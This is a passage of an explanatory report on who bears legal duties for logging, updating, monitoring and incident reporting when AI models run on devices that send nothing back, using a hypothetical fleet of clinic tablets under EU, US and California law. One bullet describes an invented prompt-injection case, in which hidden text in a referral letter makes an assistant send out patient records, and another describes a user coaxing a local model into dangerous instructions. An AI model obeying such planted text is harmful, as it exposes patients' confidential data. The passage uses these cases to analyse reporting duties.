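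A maker can pay for an audit without choosing the auditor. Protected hardware can stop an auditor from changing a score, but an auditor who wants to be hired again can still choose easy questions. For the clinic tablets, the operator could pay a fixed fee into a fund, and the health ministry could choose the auditor and send a different inspector to recheck 15 of the 290 tablets. The auditor should draw the sample itself and give the full results to both the clinics and the operator.

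## Who is legally responsible for logging, updating and reporting

The law can require a company to keep logs, fix faults and report accidents. Most of these duties fall on the company that sells the product under its own name, wherever the model runs. Some are much harder to meet when devices send nothing back, because the company can't report an accident it never hears about.

Up to five parties may be involved. The model developer trains and publishes the weights. The platform maker supplies the operating system and sometimes a model with it. The product maker sells the app or appliance, the operating organization puts it to work, and the user types the prompts. In the hypothetical clinic fleet, the operator is the product maker, the clinics are the operating organizations and the nurses are the users. (The EU's AI Act calls the product maker a "provider" and the clinic a "deployer".)

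| Duty | Who has it | Start | If the device sends nothing back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep automatic logs (EU AI Act, high-risk systems) | The product maker builds the logging; whoever controls the logs keeps them | December 2027 or August 2028 | Possible, since the log can stay on the device |
| Monitor the product after sale (same) | The product maker | The same | Partly possible, through complaints, clinics and audits |
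| Report serious incidents (same) | The product maker; the clinic must tell the maker | The same | Possible if somebody notices |
| Report exploited security flaws (EU Cyber Resilience Act) | The makers of the product and the operating system | 11 September 2026 | Possible if somebody notices |
| Provide security updates (same) | The same makers | 11 December 2027 | The maker can offer an update but can't confirm that anyone installed it |
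| Control vehicle software updates (UN Regulation 156) | The carmaker | In force | Possible, through a workshop |
| Count crisis referrals (California) | Whoever offers the companion chatbot | July 2027 | Not possible unless somebody reads the count off each device |

### Logs, monitoring and incidents under the AI Act

The AI Act requires logs and monitoring only for high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first covers uses such as hiring, credit checks and sorting emergency calls. The second covers AI in products that already need outside approval under EU safety law, such as many medical devices. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the first group and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the second. The new dates appear in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendment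 took effect on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review warns companies against treating it as a broad pause, and the Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life, but it doesn't require the device to send the log anywhere. It specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. The appliedAI Institute explains that makers of other high-risk systems have to decide what to record based on the product's purpose and risks.

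Articles 19 and 26 require product makers and operating organizations to keep these logs for at least six months, but only the logs under their control. If a clinic tablet never uploads its log, the clinic probably controls the log. The clinic would be wise to keep a copy elsewhere in case the tablet is stolen.

Article 72 is harder to meet offline. The product maker must actively and systematically collect and analyse data about how the system performs throughout its life. The data can come from organizations that operate the system and from other sources, so telephone calls to clinics and inspections of sample tablets count. Waiting for complaints would probably not count as active. The Commission still has to publish guidance on this monitoring, according to a July timeline from the Future of Privacy Forum (2026).

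Article 73 requires the maker to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days, or 10 for a death. The period can start when the organization using the system becomes aware of the incident, even if the maker hasn't heard yet. An ambulance service, for example, might use local software to sort emergency calls. If the service learns of a death but leaves its report queued on the device until the device connects a week later, the maker has three days left. Article 26 requires the service to inform the maker immediately, which it could do by telephone.

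### Open models and platform models

A developer that only publishes open weights has few of these duties. The AI Act mostly exempts systems released under free and open-source licences, unless somebody supplies them for a high-risk or prohibited use, or the Act's transparency rules apply. Developers of open general-purpose models don't have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers do, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

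The exemption from documentation ends if a model has what the Act calls systemic risk. Its developer must then track and report serious incidents. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is six operations per parameter per token, so for a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens the total is:

6 × 3 × 10⁹ × 15 × 10¹² = 2.7 × 10²³

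That is about one thirty-seventh of the threshold, so a model small enough for a clinic tablet will usually fall well below it.

The duties for a high-risk product fall on whoever builds it from the weights. If the clinic operator builds one from Gemma 4, it has to arrange the logs and reports. The same applies to an app maker that uses a platform model. The app maker could have trouble keeping a traceable log if the phone doesn't show which version of the model it is running. Article 25 requires the app maker and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access needed, but a small app maker may find it hard to negotiate such an agreement with Apple or Google.

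### Why a wrong dose may not be a vulnerability

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that can connect, even indirectly, to another device or a network, so it probably doesn't cover a toy with no radio or data port. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report any security flaw that attackers are actively exploiting and any severe security incident. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of either, and a fuller account within 72 hours. They must then send a final report within 14 days of a fix for a flaw, or within a month for a severe incident.

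The text of the Act on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, defines a vulnerability as a weakness "that can be exploited by a cyber threat". Three invented cases show how this would probably work:

- A tablet confuses milligrams with micrograms. Nobody has attacked it, so there is probably nothing to report under this Act, however badly the patient is hurt.
- A laptop's owner persuades a local model to give dangerous instructions. The Act counts a flaw as actively exploited only if a malicious actor used it without the system owner's permission, and here the owner is the one using it.
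- Hidden text in a referral letter makes an assistant send out patient records. This exposes confidential data, so the maker probably has to report it.

General product-safety law applies to some risks that the Act leaves out, but it mainly concerns consumer goods. An injured person may also be able to sue under a new EU product liability directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a maker can be liable for harm caused by the lack of a safety update that it could have supplied. A court can also presume that a product was defective if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence, which gives makers another reason to keep logs.

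The Cyber Resilience Act's duty to report depends on what the maker knows. A complaint or a news story can start the 24-hour reporting period, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, but makers don't have to search their old products for problems. A maker whose devices send nothing back will know less and so have less to report. The AI Act counters this by requiring active monitoring, but only for high-risk systems.

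The maker must also tell affected users about an exploited flaw and what they can do about it. Most of the clinic tablets won't have connected within a day, so the operator would have to phone or email the clinics.

From 11 December 2027, makers of new products must also fix security flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Automatic updates should normally be on by default, and users must be able to turn them off. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years, so a tablet that has been unused for two years can still get the updates it missed. For products sold before that date, makers have the reporting duty but generally not the update duty, unless they later change the product substantially.

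The maker may limit fixes to its latest version if users can move to that version free of charge and don't have to pay for changes to their hardware. If the clinic operator's next model needs more memory than the old tablets have, the operator can't meet this condition by telling clinics to buy new tablets.

### Medical software and vehicles

The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices and most vehicles, which have their own rules. The law may treat each function of the clinic tablets differently. Software that answers dosing questions helps decide treatment, so it is normally a medical device that needs outside approval, which makes it high-risk under the AI Act. A tool that only stores and finds notes normally isn't a medical device. Whether a summarizer is one depends largely on what its maker claims it is for. The Commission's guidelines on what counts as high-risk were still in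 draft in July 2026, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

If a model's answer about a dose seriously harms a patient, EU medical-device law requires the operator to report the incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if the patient dies. The AI Act requires a separate report only if the incident breached laws that protect fundamental rights.

In the United States, a maker that changes approved medical software may have to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that a maker can avoid this with a plan approved in advance. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make and how it will assess them, and the FDA reviews the plan with the original application. The law firm Knobbe Martens points out that the FDA's guidance isn't legally binding.

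The clinic operator might plan to replace one 4-bit copy of its model with another, and could promise to release the new copy only if it passes the refusal test and a test of 1,500 dose questions. Adding a new medical use would probably still need an application. An app built on a platform model fits this system badly, because Apple or Google chooses the changes to the model and the app's maker can't describe them in advance.

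In the United States, medical device makers generally have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or certain malfunctions after learning of them. Hospitals and some other facilities must report deaths and serious injuries within ten working days, but this rule excludes doctors' offices. A small clinic may therefore have no duty to report these events, and if its tablet sends no data back to the maker, the maker may never learn of them.

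UN Regulation 156 requires carmakers to have a certified process for software updates. Before each update, the carmaker must check whether it affects any system the authorities have approved. If an update fails, the vehicle must restore the previous version or enter a safe state. The EU has applied this to new cars since July 2024. The regulation covers only vehicles that permit software updates. It controls how carmakers update them but doesn't require carmakers to correct a voice assistant that gives bad advice.

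### Companion chatbots in California

California's companion-chatbot law, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), has applied since January 2026. Its duties fall on anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state. It makes no exception for local models, so it covers a virtual-friend app on a phone even if no conversation leaves the phone. The law exempts simple voice-controlled speakers and tools used only for business operations, which probably include the clinic tablets. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that the boundaries are uncertain for general-purpose chatbots.

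An offline app can meet most of the law's duties, such as showing a crisis line to someone who mentions suicide. From July 2027, however, the operator must report each year how many times the app did this. The report can't include anything that identifies users, so each device would need to send only a count. A total with added noise might not satisfy the law, which requires the actual number.

A second law, signed in September 2026, replaces the rules for children from July 2027. By default, a child can use a companion chatbot for one hour at a stretch and two hours a day, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. A local timer can enforce these limits, but only a parent using a linked account can change them. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that the operator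 must also, in some cases, notify a parent when a child threatens self-harm. An offline device can't send that message.

California has gone further on toys and will ban the sale of those with companion chatbots until 2031, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts Five Children’s Online Privacy Laws*. From January 2027, the platform maker must also ensure that the operating system asks for the user's age when someone sets up an account and gives apps an age range on request.

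OpenAI publicly supported the new chatbot rules for children, while the trade group TechNet would rather have lawmakers enforce existing laws than pass new ones.

### How much monitoring privacy law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary, with stricter rules for health data. The AI Act leaves room for these limits because it doesn't require companies to collect every conversation, and its six-month minimum for keeping logs doesn't apply where data-protection law provides otherwise. A clinic could probably comply with both laws by keeping a log without conversation text for six months and erasing any conversation text after 14 days.

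The EU's ePrivacy Directive also generally requires consent before a company reads information from someone's device, unless the company strictly needs it to provide a service the person asked for. The rule covers even information that identifies nobody, so an operator that collects only noisy totals may still need consent. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, applies the rule in its guidelines to results that software calculates on the device and then sends out. A clinic might be able to consent for its own tablets in the contract, but it should check this with a lawyer.

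The Cyber Resilience Act requires products to minimize the data they process and to record security-related activity, but it lets users turn the recording off. The AI Act has no such option for high-risk systems.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs should cover more than inputs, outputs and errors, because many failures come from confusion over who was supposed to check the AI's work. A log that showed this confusion would help an investigator, but it would also record in detail how each nurse works.

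Civil-liberties groups worry that a surveillance system will expand beyond its original purpose. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, raised this objection to Apple's 2021 plan to scan photos on iPhones. The same objection could apply to compulsory logs, but it is much stronger against logs that upload conversations than against a log that stays in the clinic and contains no text.

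### When nobody has a duty

Suppose a man installs a free app on his laptop and downloads a hobbyist's 4-bit version of a company's open-weight model. The model gives him dangerous advice about his heart medicine. The AI Act puts no duties on him, because its definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The GDPR also excludes purely personal activities.

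Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a company that supplies the app as part of its business, even free of charge, has to deal with security flaws in it, but bad medical advice probably isn't a security flaw. The Act also gives some duties to organizations that support open-source software. These include reporting, but only to the extent that the organization is involved in developing the product, according to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026). It is unclear whether the Act covers a file of weights at all, because it defines software as "computer code". The hobbyist isn't running a business and probably has no duties. So probably nobody has to log the conversation, replace the file or report what happened.

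Legal responsibility changes if a clinic manager installs the same model on an office laptop and tells nurses to use it for doses. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, someone who gives an AI system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. Once the high-risk rules apply, the clinic could have to log and monitor a model that nobody there knows how to repair. If a nurse installs the model without telling anyone, it is less clear that the clinic counts as a deployer, which the Act defines as someone using an AI system under their own authority.

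The company responsible for a product model can also go out of business. The Cyber Resilience Act requires a maker that is closing down to warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users. If the clinic operator went bankrupt, medical-device law would apply to any function that counts as a medical device, but there might be no company left to repair the model. The clinics would have to find another supplier or stop using the model.
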